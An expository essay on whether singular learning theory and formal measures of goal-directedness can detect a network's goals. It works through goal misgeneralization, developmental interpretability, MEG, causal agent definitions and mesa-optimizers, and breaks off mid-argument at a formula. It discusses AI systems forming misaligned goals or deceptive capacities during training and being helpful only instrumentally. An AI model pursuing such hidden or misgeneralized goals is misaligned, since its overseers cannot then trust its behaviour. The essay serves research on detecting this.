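# Whether singular learning theory can recognize goals inside neural networks

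## What singular learning theory measures, and why goals are in question

Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics that studies learning machines through the geometry of their errors. Sumio Watanabe has developed it over more than two decades, and neural networks are its main application in AI. Training adjusts a network's weights, the many numbers that determine what it computes, until the network makes few errors on its examples. Many settings of the weights do about equally well. The theory describes how much the weights can vary around a trained setting without the network doing worse. Some AI safety researchers have recently used it to track how structure forms inside networks during training, partly in the hope of detecting a dangerous goal while it is still developing, before the network acts on it. It is unclear whether the theory's measurements can identify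 a goal or only show that some structure is present and how complex it is.

Two agents are each trained to steer a mouse around a board of squares, with a reward for reaching a piece of cheese that is always in the top-left corner. One learns to head for the corner, the other for the cheese. During training they take the same steps and earn the same reward, so no test drawn from the training situations can distinguish them. If the cheese is then moved to the middle of the board, the corner-seeking agent walks past it. This example follows the Cheese in the Corner environment in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). Researchers call this kind of failure goal misgeneralization, in which an agent in new situations competently pursues a different goal from the one its trainers meant to instill. In the standard case, which Levine (2026) recounts in *Math for AI Safety*,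 an agent trained on video-game levels with a coin at the right-hand end learned to move right and kept doing so after the coin was moved.

Moving the cheese shows which goal an agent has in a toy world, because the experimenter already suspects what the two rival goals are and can stage a situation where they conflict. With a large system, the experimenter may not know which goals to suspect or how to make them conflict. This is why looking at the weights directly is appealing. Could a measurement of the weights, made while the cheese is still in the corner, reveal any difference between the two agents?

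### Policies, regret and the loss landscape

A policy is an agent's decision rule: it takes what the agent observes and gives a probability for each action. The network's weights, written w, fix the policy. Over an episode the agent collects rewards, and the expected total is R(w). Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended singular learning theory to agents by working with regret, the gap between the best achievable expected reward and the reward the policy earns:

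G(w) = R_max − R(w)

A perfect policy has zero regret. If both mice take shortest paths to the corner, both have zero regret in training.

For networks that predict things, such as language models, the corresponding quantity is the loss L(w), the average negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct answer. The loss landscape is like a map on which each place is a possible setting of the weights and its height is the loss (or regret). The landscapes of neural networks have flat valleys and places where valleys cross, because many changes to the weights don't change the network's function. For example, if a network multiplies some internal value by zero, the weights that produce that value can be anything. Models like this are called singular. Classical statistics assumes instead that the ground rises in every direction from the lowest point, as in a bowl.

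The theory also needs a posterior. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which spreads probability over all settings of the weights, and reweights it as data arrive to get the posterior. After n examples, the probability of a setting w is proportional to its prior probability times exp(−nLₙ(w)), where Lₙ is the average loss on those examples, so settings with higher loss lose probability exponentially fast. Elliott and colleagues replace the loss with regret, on the principle that a policy's probability should fall exponentially as its regret grows. Because an agent's experience depends on the policy that gathered it, they weight each recorded episode by how much more or less likely the candidate policy was to choose the same actions than the policy that gathered it. Everything about the environment cancels out of that ratio, so the calculation does not require knowing how the environment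 works.

### The learning coefficient

Take a trained setting w* at the bottom of a valley and choose a small tolerance ε. Collect all the nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum, and call their volume V(ε). As ε shrinks the volume shrinks too, and the question is how fast. Watanabe discovered that for singular models the volume follows a power law,

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

apart from a logarithmic factor in some cases. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. Watanabe's original version covered the whole space of weights. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted it to the neighborhood of one particular solution and devised a way to estimate it. Their local version is the one that people estimate for trained networks.

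Two examples with two weights, u and v, show what the exponent λ measures. If the loss is u² + v², the settings within ε of the minimum form a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ = 1. If the loss is (u + v)², the weights can move along the line u + v = 0 without changing the loss. The near-optimal settings then form a strip along that line with a width proportional to √ε, so λ = 1/2. On a square running from −1 to 1 in both directions, tightening the tolerance ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 shrinks the disc's area a hundredfold, from about 0.031 to 0.00031, but shrinks the strip's area only tenfold, from about 0.39 to 0.04.

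A lower λ therefore means more room near the solution, which in this theory means a simpler solution. Lau and colleagues explain that specifying the weights takes about λ more bits each time the permitted error halves. In a classical bowl with d weights, λ is d/2, so each weight contributes 1/2. The landscape (u + v)² has two weights, but only their sum affects the loss, so λ is 1/2. Counting free directions is not always enough to find λ. The loss u²v⁴ has λ = 1/4 where its valleys cross, which is less than a single ordinary weight would contribute.

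### Free energy

The learning coefficient matters for learning because of a formula of Watanabe's. The free energy F of a region of the landscape is minus the logarithm of its unnormalized posterior probability, so regions with low free energy hold most of the probability. With smaller terms left out,

F = nL + λ log n

where L is the loss at the best point of the region. The term nL is the price of inaccuracy and grows in proportion to the amount of data. The term λ log n is the price of complexity. It comes from the volume law: with n examples the posterior concentrates on settings within roughly 1/n of the minimum, those settings have a volume of about (1/n)^λ, and minus the logarithm of that is λ log n.

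Because n grows faster than log n, the balance between the two terms shifts as data accumulate. Suppose the trainers occasionally put the cheese somewhere else, so that the corner-seeking policy is worse by 0.01 per episode, and that its learning coefficient is lower by 10 (both numbers are invented). The corner-seeking solution has the lower free energy as long as 0.01n is less than 10 log n, which holds up to about 9,100 episodes. Beyond that, the cheese-seeking solution has the lower free energy, and the posterior jumps from one region to the other. Statisticians and physicists call such a jump a phase transition. When Elliott and colleagues trained agents in a gridworld much like this one, their estimates of λ did rise as regret fell.

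If the cheese is always in the corner, the accuracy terms are equal, so the posterior concentrates on the less complex solution, the one with the smaller λ. More data does not change this. Heading for a fixed corner is plausibly simpler, since the agent can ignore where the cheese is. As Levine points out, nothing in the theory makes the simpler solution the intended one. It could be a shortcut that fails elsewhere.

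### Looking at one component

A single number for a whole network is coarse. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) measured one component at a time. A component is a part of the network, such as a layer or an attention head (a unit that moves information between positions in a text). They hold every other weight at its trained value, let only the component's weights vary, and find the volume exponent of that smaller space, called the refined learning coefficient. They also change the data used to compute the loss, for example from general text to computer code, to see how much a component matters for one kind of material.

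Refined coefficients do not generally add up to the coefficient of the whole network. For the loss u² + v², each weight alone has a coefficient of 1/2, and the two sum to the total of 1. For (u + v)², each weight alone also has a coefficient of 1/2, but the total is only 1/2, because the two weights can change together without changing the loss. Holding one weight fixed removes that freedom. A refined coefficient measures a component with the rest of the network held fixed, so it misses redundancy shared between components.

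Susceptibilities measure what a component responds to. The idea comes from physics, where an experimenter who cannot see inside a magnet applies a weak field and records how the magnetization changes. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied it to neural networks. They start with an observable φ, a function of the weights. It is usually the excess loss when one component varies and the rest of the network stays at its trained values. Then they mix a small fraction h of other data into the training data, such as legal text into general web text, and ask how the posterior average of φ changes. The susceptibility χ is the rate of that change at h = 0, divided by nβ, where β is a constant that sets how sharply the posterior concentrates on weights with low loss.

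Nobody has to retrain the network to find it. The shift in data changes the loss at each setting by h times ΔL, the loss on the new data minus the loss on the old. Settings that do relatively well on the new data gain posterior probability, and if φ tends to be high at those settings, its average goes up. Worked out to first order, this gives

χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

the negative covariance of φ and ΔL under the original posterior. The response to a change in the data is thus already present in how the two quantities vary together before the change. When φ is a component's excess loss, nβ times its posterior average approximates the refined learning coefficient. The susceptibility can then be read, loosely, as the rate at which that component's complexity changes with the data.

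Baker and colleagues also compute susceptibilities for single tokens, the words or word-pieces that a language model predicts. They then subtract each component's average. A negative result indicates that changes to the component that raise the overall loss also tend to make the token less likely, so the component probably helps to predict it. A positive result suggests that the component hinders that prediction.

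In *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, Elliott and Murfet (2026) use a toy experiment to show how responses can reveal hidden structure. They simulated a 20-by-20 grid of magnets, each pointing up or down and influencing its neighbors, with a wall down the middle that had one small gap. Then they computed the covariance between a single magnet on the left and the total magnetization of each half. At intermediate temperatures, the covariance with the left half was more than 25 times the covariance with the right, so the wall could be detected without looking at the layout. In a neural network, components take the place of the two halves, and data points take the place of the single magnet.

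### Bayesian theory, gradient-trained networks

Researchers estimate each of these quantities by sampling from the posterior near the trained weights, usually with Langevin sampling. This method takes many small steps, each combining a gradient computed on a batch of data, a pull back toward the trained weights, and random noise. The average rise in loss over the sampled weights, multiplied by nβ, estimates the learning coefficient. Covariances over such samples estimate susceptibilities.

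*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) notes that estimators that rely on this sampling need many passes through the data to settle. Lau and colleagues found their estimates accurate on deep linear networks of up to 100 million weights, where the true values are known from theory. For transformers, the architecture behind language models, the true values are not known. Wang and colleagues do not claim that their absolute estimates for transformers are accurate, but they see some reason to trust the order, meaning that if one attention head's estimate is higher than another's, its true coefficient probably is too.

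A deeper problem is that the theorems concern Bayesian learning, which updates a probability distribution over parameter settings as data arrive. Engineers instead use stochastic gradient descent, which moves a single setting toward lower loss in small noisy steps and need not end up where the distribution is most concentrated. The definition of λ is also shaky in the middle of training, because it assumes a local minimum. On a plateau that still has a way down, the volume of nearby settings that do as well or better does not shrink to zero. Levine lists finding the right replacement definition as part of an open problem.

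The practical response has been to treat Bayesian learning as an idealized model and check its predictions on real networks, a strategy laid out in the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) cites some encouraging evidence from transformers trained on a regression task. During training, these networks first approached a general solution with a low estimated λ and then settled into a memorizing solution with a higher one, which is the order the free energy formula predicts as n grows. This supports the analogy in a small, well-understood case, but it is not enough to justify treating the training of large models in general as a Bayesian process.

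### The hope of catching goals as they form

In 2023, researchers from singular learning theory and AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what people want) proposed a program called developmental interpretability, by analogy with developmental biology, which explains an animal partly by how its embryo formed. Interpretability researchers had mostly analyzed networks after training. Under the new program, they would look for the moments during training when structure appears. The proposal rested on the conjecture that most of the sudden changes seen in training are phase transitions as singular learning theory defines them. The learning coefficient was a natural way to detect these transitions.

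Developmental stages are the stretches of training between transitions, when behavior or geometry is roughly steady. Wang and colleagues divide the training of a small two-layer transformer into five stages. The network first learns common pairs of words, then longer and interrupted phrases. It then forms attention heads that attend to the previous token, followed by "induction heads", which continue a sequence that has already occurred in the text. In the last stage, the network converges.

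The modest hope for alignment was that detecting a transition would show researchers when and where to apply other tools. The ambitious hope was that developers could intervene, or stop the training run, while misaligned values or a capacity for deception were forming. This also requires that such things form in a transition that the instruments can detect, and that someone recognizes what has formed.

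Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argued for the program more fully in their position paper. They observe that most alignment techniques work by choosing training data. The data shape a network's internal structure, which determines how the network behaves in new situations. Two networks can perform equally well in training but compute their answers differently, so behavioral tests can miss the difference. They apply the free energy formula to a simple, misaligned solution and a complex, aligned one. Even if the aligned solution fits the training data best, the posterior can concentrate on the misaligned one for any realistic amount of data, if it is simple enough. They conclude that alignment needs a science of how data shape structure, which would let people work out what a network has learned and eventually choose data to produce a given structure. They acknowledge that agents pose a further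 challenge, because an agent's actions help determine its own training data.

The argument is a persuasive warning that training may favor a simplified version of what the developers wanted, and the formula supplies a mechanism. But the argument is incomplete as a detection method because it assumes which solution is "aligned" and which is "misaligned". The formula contains only a loss and a complexity for each region, so someone who estimated both λs for a real network would still need another way to find out which solution was which.

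### Structure, goal-likeness, and the goal itself

The hope of finding goals in the geometry runs together three questions that need different evidence.

One question is whether the network has structure. In the cheese world, this might mean whether some part of the network has come to depend on where the cheese is. Learning coefficients and susceptibilities are directly relevant to this question. In *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) argue that susceptibilities reveal changes inside an agent that its policy alone does not show.

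A goal is, roughly, an outcome that a system's behavior or internal computation is organized to bring about, though researchers have proposed several competing formal definitions. An attention head that matches brackets is a structure, but few people would say it has a goal. A mouse in a maze that compares several routes and takes the one it rates best is running a search, which is a better candidate. But a table that lists the right move for every square could produce the same steps. Calling one of them goal-like and the other not requires a definition that distinguishes them, and volume exponents do not supply one.

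We can be confident that the mouse has a goal without knowing whether it is the corner or the cheese. Suppose we estimated λ = 40 for one agent and λ = 55 for the other. The gap would be good evidence that they had learned different solutions, and it would be reasonable to guess that the simpler one ignores the cheese. But that would be a guess about the goal based on a measure of complexity. To check it, we would have to move the cheese, or change something inside the network, and watch where the mouse goes.

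## Formal definitions of goal-directedness

Measuring whether one mouse wants the corner and the other wants the cheese requires a stricter definition of "wants". Levine treats precise mathematical definitions of "goal" and "belief" as not yet found. The proposed definitions differ mainly in what they take as input. Some require only a record of what the system does, while others require knowing what it would do if the world worked differently, or what computation it runs internally.

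### Goals as predictions of behavior

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that attributing goals to a system is a way of predicting its behavior. We take the "intentional stance" toward a chess program when we assume that it wants to win and so expect it to play good moves. On this view, we may attribute a goal to a system whenever doing so helps us predict its behavior, even if we know nothing about its internals.

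*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. Its example is also a mouse. Cheese lies to the mouse's left or right with equal probability, and the mouse sees where it is before stepping left or right. To measure how strongly the mouse is directed at the cheese, an investigator first writes down a utility function U, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, and then works out how a mouse with that utility function would behave. A clumsy mouse may want cheese as much as a skilled one, so MEG does not assume that the mouse always makes the best choice. For each level of expected utility that a mouse could reach, it uses the policy that reaches that level and is otherwise as random as possible. With a single decision, these policies give each action a probability proportional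 to exp(β × the action's expected utility). At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, and when β is large it almost always takes the better action.

MEG is the margin by which the best of these policies beats a uniform guess at predicting what the mouse really does:

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π[ Σ_D ( log π′(D | o_D) − log(1/|D|) ) ]

Here π is the actual policy, π′ ranges over the maximally random policies for U, and the sum runs over the agent's decisions D. The agent observes o_D before each decision and has |D| actions to choose from.

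If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the best predictor gives that action probability 1, whose logarithm is 0. A uniform guess has a log probability of ln ½ ≈ −0.693. The difference is the MEG, and here it is ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms), the maximum for a single two-way choice. If the mouse goes to the cheese only 80% of the time, the best predictor also gives the cheese probability 0.8, which requires β = ln 2. Its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.500, so MEG is about 0.193. If the mouse moves at random, MEG is zero.

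MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. At 0.693 nats, the observed action is twice as probable under the goal hypothesis as under chance; at 0.193, the factor is about 1.2. Longer tasks allow more evidence, so ten two-way choices can score up to 6.93. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, and a utility that the agent cannot affect always scores zero. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.693, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because the score is meant to measure how unlikely the behavior is to have come about by accident, and they note that a minus sign could be added if the distinction matters.

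Any measure of this kind has to deal with the fact that every policy maximizes some utility function, namely the one that assigns 1 to doing exactly what the policy does and 0 to anything else. MEG does this by having the investigator choose which variables the utility functions may depend on, and leave out the system's own actions. If utility can depend only on where the mouse ends up, a mouse that wanders aimlessly does not get a perfect score for pursuing wandering as a goal. Another solution would be to penalize complicated utility functions. MacDermott and colleagues see little use in scoring a language model against the text it writes, because the text is its action and every deterministic policy gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions.

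When the utility function is unknown, the measure is the highest score across a class of utility functions. The function with that score may not be the agent's goal, as an experiment in a small gridworld with a cliff and wind shows. The experiment widened the rewarded region from one square to four and computed a new optimal policy each time. The score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, while the best score over a flexible class of utility functions stayed between 32 and 36. The optimal policy always headed for the nearest rewarded squares, so "reach those squares" predicted it better than the actual reward did. An agent that is optimal for one goal can therefore look more strongly directed at a narrower one, because its behavior doesn't show that it values the other squares equally.

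The corner and cheese example shows the same problem more clearly. Suppose the corner is on the left, and the cheese is there too during training. The corner-seeking mouse and the cheese-seeking mouse both always go left, so each scores 0.693 for "reach the corner" and 0.693 for "reach the cheese". If the cheese then appears on either side with equal probability, the corner-seeking mouse still scores 0.693 for the corner but zero for the cheese, because it finds the cheese only half the time. The cheese-seeking mouse's scores are reversed. MEG can therefore distinguish the two goals only by using behavior from situations where they conflict. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a score holds only for the situations it was computed on. Even two almost identical policies can get very different scores if a single different action at the start takes them to different parts of the environment.

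Means and ends are also hard to separate this way. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's decisions can affect a final outcome only through some intermediate state, its goal-directedness score is at least as high for the intermediate state as for the outcome. This helps with detection, because an agent that pursues a distant outcome must also look goal-directed toward the nearer states through which it acts. But it makes the agent's ultimate goal harder to identify.

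MEG as defined uses only behavior, but MacDermott and colleagues hope to extend it to a network's internals with utility functions that take its hidden states (its internal activations) as input instead of the state of the world. If some simple function of the activations predicted the mouse's choices well, that would hint at which internal quantity the mouse acts to bring about. They have not yet done this, and it could also give the trivial result. Activations often record what the agent has just done, and a flexible enough utility function could assign high utility to whatever action they record.

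Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, looked for a measure that is easier to compute. They consider two ways of producing a policy. The first draws a policy at random. The second draws a reward function at random and takes a near-optimal policy for it. A policy's goal-directedness is the ratio of its probability under the second procedure to its probability under the first, and a trained classifier estimates this ratio. A variant compares sparse rewards, which are given in only a few states, with dense ones. To try this on language models, they fine-tuned copies of Llama-2-7B with a loss on either one random token per sequence (sparse) or all tokens (dense), and trained a classifier on the activations. The classifier could still distinguish sparsely from densely trained models when they had been trained on a different set of mathematics problems. It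 therefore detects a real internal signature of how the loss was spread over the tokens. The method assumes that this signature amounts to having a goal, and the classifier does not identify which goal it might be.

### Agents as systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adopt a different policy if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit fits this definition, because it would change the price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. The paper uses the example of a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe to argue that good results are not enough. If we treat the rock's size as a two-way decision, it gets the full 0.693 nats for stopping the water, but the rock is not an agent under this definition because its size would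 have been the same if the pipe had been wider.

The definition takes causal structure as input, and this structure has to be found through experiments. In the paper's example, a mouse on ice chooses left or right. It goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the mouse finds it 70% of the time by choosing right (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and 30% of the time by choosing left. If an experimenter lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1 and lets the mouse learn this over many rounds, an adaptive mouse switches to choosing left. It also switches if the cheese's probabilities stay the same but the ice gets worse and the mouse slips 75% of the time.

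So the mouse responds to both the ice and the cheese. A further test shows whether it cares about its position for its own sake or only as a way to get cheese. The experimenter makes the mouse's chance of getting cheese independent of where it ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, position was only a means. This intervention separates means from ends, which MEG could not do from behavior alone. The experimenter also checks that the mouse stops adjusting when its choice has no effects, which confirms that it was adjusting because of the consequences. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct diagram of decisions and utilities, under demanding assumptions. The experimenter must be able to impose any such change, and the agents must know about it and respond optimally.

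Kenton and colleagues point out that a policy learned by reinforcement learning generally does not count as an agent once its weights are fixed, which is awkward for anyone who studies trained networks. If the controls were reversed, so that "left" moved the mouse right, a mouse with fixed weights would keep pressing the wrong button until it was retrained. The agent is therefore the policy together with its training process, just as a thermostat is an agent only together with the engineers who would have wired it differently for a cooler than for a heater. The cheese-seeking mouse does turn toward cheese in a new place, but its policy doesn't change, because it already takes the position of the cheese as an input. A frozen network could still qualify as an agent if it had learned to notice reversed controls within an episode and compensate.

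MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Discovering Agents*, object that the procedure depends on how someone draws the diagram. Each variable must be labeled as either an ordinary event or a rule that governs events, such as how slippery the ice is. The same mouse can be drawn with or without the variables for rules, and the procedure finds an agent only in the version that has them. Kenton and colleagues do give the labels some practical meaning. A change to a rule lasts over many episodes, so the mouse can learn about it, while a change to an event happens in a single episode and takes the mouse by surprise. But they agree that the choice of variables matters. In one common design, a component called the actor picks actions and another, the critic, predicts their reward. In a detailed diagram of this design, the procedure finds two agents, an actor whose goal is a high score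 from the critic and a critic whose goal is accurate prediction. In a diagram that omits some of the variables, it finds one agent whose goal is reward, and both descriptions are correct.

### Goals inside a search

Neither approach requires an account of the computation that produces the behavior. That computation matters for safety because a system with bad objectives may be helpful only as a means to those objectives, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes.

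In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) define an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score highly on an objective that the system itself represents explicitly. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer ran the search and the cap runs none. Similarly, training may optimize a network to do something without the network itself being an optimizer. They call a trained network that runs its own search a mesa-optimizer, and the objective of that search the mesa-objective.

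Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the mesa-objective from the behavioral objective, which a perfect observer would infer from the system's actions. Even a bottle cap has a behavioral objective, which is to behave like a bottle cap, and this is the trivial result again. A mesa-objective is a property of the system's computation, and it need not match the reward either. They imagine an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. Its search may rate plans by whether they lead to a door or by whether they lead to something red. Its behavior would show which only in a maze with blue doors and other red objects. Someone who could inspect the search could in principle tell which it uses even in the original mazes.

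Search is hard to recognize. Many policy networks compute a score for every action and favor the one with the highest score. On a loose reading, this counts as evaluating options and selecting among them, so the definition excludes almost nothing. A stricter reading would require the scores to come from predicted consequences, but then we need to know what counts as prediction and how explicit an "explicitly represented" objective has to be. Hubinger and colleagues give no mathematical test for either. They also say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for the coherent pursuit of an objective, which is their main concern. A network might pursue an objective quite consistently using many learned rules of thumb, and a search detector would miss it.

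### When behavior implies structure

The agent structure problem is whether sufficiently impressive behavior guarantees the right kind of mechanism. All this would matter less if it did. Scott Garrabrant posed the problem in a short post in 2019. It became better known when John Wentworth wrote about it and offered a bounty for progress, according to *Agent structure problem*.

Alex Altair and a small team he led tried to state it more exactly in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024). Their working hypothesis is that agent structure has three parts: a model of the world that updates with observations, a planning module that proposes actions and uses the model to predict their outcomes, and a representation of values used to pick the preferred outcome. They imagine running every policy in some large class through every environment in another class and discarding the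 policies that do badly. They then ask whether the remaining policies have agent structure.

A policy can perform well without being an agent if the environments are too similar. In mazes without loops, for example, a policy that follows the left-hand wall always gets out, and it has no plan or model of anything. Varied environments rule out this policy, but not a look-up table that lists the right action for every possible sequence of observations. Such a table has almost no structure, but it is enormous. With four possible observations per step, there are about 1.1 trillion different sequences of twenty observations. Altair's team therefore suggests limiting the length of a policy's description, with a limit high enough to allow genuine agents. A policy that performs as well as the table within that limit must have compressed it somehow, and the team hopes that the compression has to look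 like an agent. They would like a formula that takes a network's size, running time and performance and returns the least amount of agent structure it must contain. They do not call this a conjecture yet, because they have not defined terms such as "amount of agent structure".

Somebody or something probably also had to search for the table's entries, in which case the agent structure may lie in the process that produced the table. Kenton and colleagues make a similar point about thermostats. This possibility is a reason not to expect a clean theorem about the finished network alone.

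*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent with low enough regret on a sufficiently diverse set of simple goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, and that its policy encodes all the information needed to simulate that environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and agents that act partly at random. A world model is only the first of the three parts that Altair's team looks for, however. The proof also assumes the goal is known, so it cannot be used to find an unknown goal. It recovers a world model from a policy and a goal, whereas planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a policy and a world model.

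### Whether an objective measure is possible

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. On this view, a score describes how well a system fits the formal model someone has chosen for it, rather than a property of the system.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's cases do little to undermine MEG. They put MacDermott's mouse in a grid with no cheese, or replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. Random wandering then works as well as any other strategy, so it looks the same as determined pursuit. MEG gives every policy a score of zero in both cases, at least if the utility function records only the outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard find this unsatisfying because zero is then also the highest possible score, but zero is reasonable if the score measures evidence of goals.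 MacDermott and colleagues say explicitly that a lack of evidence does not show a lack of goals. The cases do show that behavior cannot distinguish an agent with no goal from one that has a goal but no power to pursue it, which is why a later measure for language models corrects for capability.

Their argument about granularity is better. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. Any description of a goal can be made more specific by adding another condition, and there is no general way to tell which version the mouse has. Experiments such as offering it cream cheese can eliminate candidates one at a time, but the list of candidates never ends.

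Rajcic and Søgaard also argue against looking for goals inside networks. Different networks can implement the same goal in different ways, so a detector built on some of them may fail on others. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained another classifier to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. It did no better than chance. This is weaker evidence than they take it to be, because a network's neurons can usually be reordered without changing what it computes, which makes raw weights a poor basis for comparison. Singular learning theory starts from this kind of redundancy. The networks also differ objectively, since each would presumably do better on its own task, and classifying points is hardly a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the failure may be due to the type of classifier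 they used.

In another of their examples, which is harder to resolve, a mouse learns to look for something yellow in a world where the only yellow thing is cheese. Whether the mouse is looking for cheese depends partly on the world, so inspecting its brain can't settle the question. This is a problem for any method meant to read a complete description of a goal from the weights.

The best reply to the general charge comes from Dennett, who anticipated it in *The intentional stance*. He imagines Martians who can predict everything people do from physics, without ever thinking of them as having beliefs or desires. Dennett argues that our beliefs still wouldn't exist only in the eye of less clever beholders, because the Martians would be missing objective patterns in human behavior that support predictions and that nobody can describe without the intentional stance. *Grokking the Intentional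 Stance* quotes his summary that belief is "a perfectly objective phenomenon" which only someone using this predictive strategy can discern.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) applies a similar idea to formal measures, arguing that a score like MEG makes the interpretation explicit and relative to stated candidate goals. Velocity is similar, since it depends on the chosen frame of reference but not on anyone's opinion once that frame is fixed. Two investigators who agree on the variables, the candidate goals and the situations will compute the same MEG for the same mouse.

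This answers the claim that measurement is impossible, but it does not show that a system has a single true goal. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), which works only from external behavior, assumes that one system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways. In safety work, people mostly choose the frame based on the outcomes they fear. That is a reasonable way to decide which goals to test for, but it also means that a goal nobody thought to list can go unnoticed. Rajcic and Søgaard accept the measures as tools, provided that users state the assumptions, and recommend watching how agents behave in realistic simulations, as the experiment of moving the cheese does on a small scale.

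### What each definition requires of a measurement

To measure goals in the predictive sense, researchers must list candidate goals, or at least the variables that goals may depend on, and then obtain evidence from situations where the candidates would lead to different actions. A number computed for one network in one set of situations, without reference to any candidates, cannot measure goals in this sense, however accurate it is.

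The causal definition requires counterfactual environments. We need to know what policy the mouse would have if its actions had other consequences and it had the chance to learn about them, not just how it behaves in its current environment. For most trained networks, that means comparing the outcomes of different training runs or having a theory that predicts them. A susceptibility also describes a response to changed data, but it describes how a posterior responds, not how a retrained mouse would.

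For learned optimizers, the measurement has to identify a step that evaluates options and a step that selects among them, and show that the selection depends on the evaluation. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) proposes intervention-based tests for a related problem, distinguishing systems that only appear to have goals from mechanisms that store goal information. For the mouse, such a test would mean finding where the network rates routes, raising the rating of a bad one, and checking whether the mouse takes it.

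## What the mathematics can and cannot tell apart

The learning coefficient meets none of the requirements in the formal definitions. A short argument also shows that networks with different goals can have the same coefficient.

### Different goals with the same coefficient

Suppose there is a clock on the board as well as the cheese. The mouse's network is fully connected, meaning that every input feeds every unit of the first layer. Some inputs encode where the cheese is, and an equal number encode where the clock is. We train the network in a world that rewards reaching the cheese, and write W for its first-layer weights. Then we build a second world in which cheese and clock have exchanged roles, so that the reward is for reaching the clock, and we exchange the weights that read the two objects in the same way. If P is the permutation that swaps the inputs, the new weights are WP⁻¹, and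 for every situation x in the old world

(WP⁻¹)(Px) = Wx

The later layers receive the same signals, so the mouse makes the same moves and has the same loss, but it now goes to the clock. The same holds for every nearby setting of the weights. Swapping coordinates doesn't change volumes, so V(ε) is the same for both mice at every tolerance ε, and so is λ. This argument does not come from a published source, but it is easy to check.

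The argument that two goals have the same learning coefficient applies only if relabeling the inputs turns one goal into the other. No relabeling turns seeking the corner into seeking the cheese, because a corner-seeking mouse can ignore an input that a cheese-seeking mouse needs, so their coefficients may well differ. The argument also depends on the architecture. A convolutional network applies the same small filter all over an image, so it treats neighboring pixels differently from distant ones. If the pixels were scrambled, rearranging the network's weights generally would not produce an equivalent network.

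Both goals can also lie in a single landscape. Suppose that in training the cheese and the clock are always on the same side, and cut the network down to two weights, u for the cheese and v for the clock. Each input is +1 if the object is on the right and −1 if it is on the left. The output should be +1 for "go right" and −1 for "go left". Since the two inputs always agree, the squared error is

L = (u + v − 1)²

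The cheese-seeking mouse is at (1, 0) and the clock-seeking mouse is at (0, 1). Both lie on the same straight line of minimum loss, where λ is 1/2 everywhere. The mouse at (3, −2) is also on this line, and it heads for the cheese and away from the clock.

### A table and a search with the same coefficient

It is hard to tell from λ even whether a network runs a search, whatever the search is for, because λ adds up over independent parts. If the loss is a sum K₁ + K₂ whose terms depend on separate weights, the volume of near-optimal settings shrinks like ε^λ₁ times ε^λ₂, so the total is λ₁ + λ₂. A fully determined parameter, one that raises the loss quadratically whichever way it moves, contributes 1/2. Such sums are common. Elliott and Murfet use the splitting lemma, by which the loss near a minimum can be written in suitable coordinates as a sum of squares plus a remainder that depends only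 on the other coordinates.

Suppose two mice make identical moves, but one looks them up in a table and has λ = 3, while the other searches over routes and has λ = 4 (the example and its numbers are invented). If the first mouse is also given an unrelated job, such as predicting the room's brightness as a straight line in the time of day, its λ rises to 4 as well, because the slope and intercept are each fully determined and add 1/2 apiece. Therefore, no threshold on λ can be used to establish that a mouse is searching.

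Refined coefficients help if the brightness predictor is in a component of its own, but if it shares a layer with the table, that layer's refined coefficient is ambiguous in the same way.

### Posterior odds between goals that fit equally well

A difference in λ can still favor one goal over another. When two solutions have the same loss, the terms nL in their free energies cancel and leave a difference of Δλ log n. The posterior odds are the exponential of that difference:

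odds ≈ n^Δλ in favor of the solution with the smaller λ

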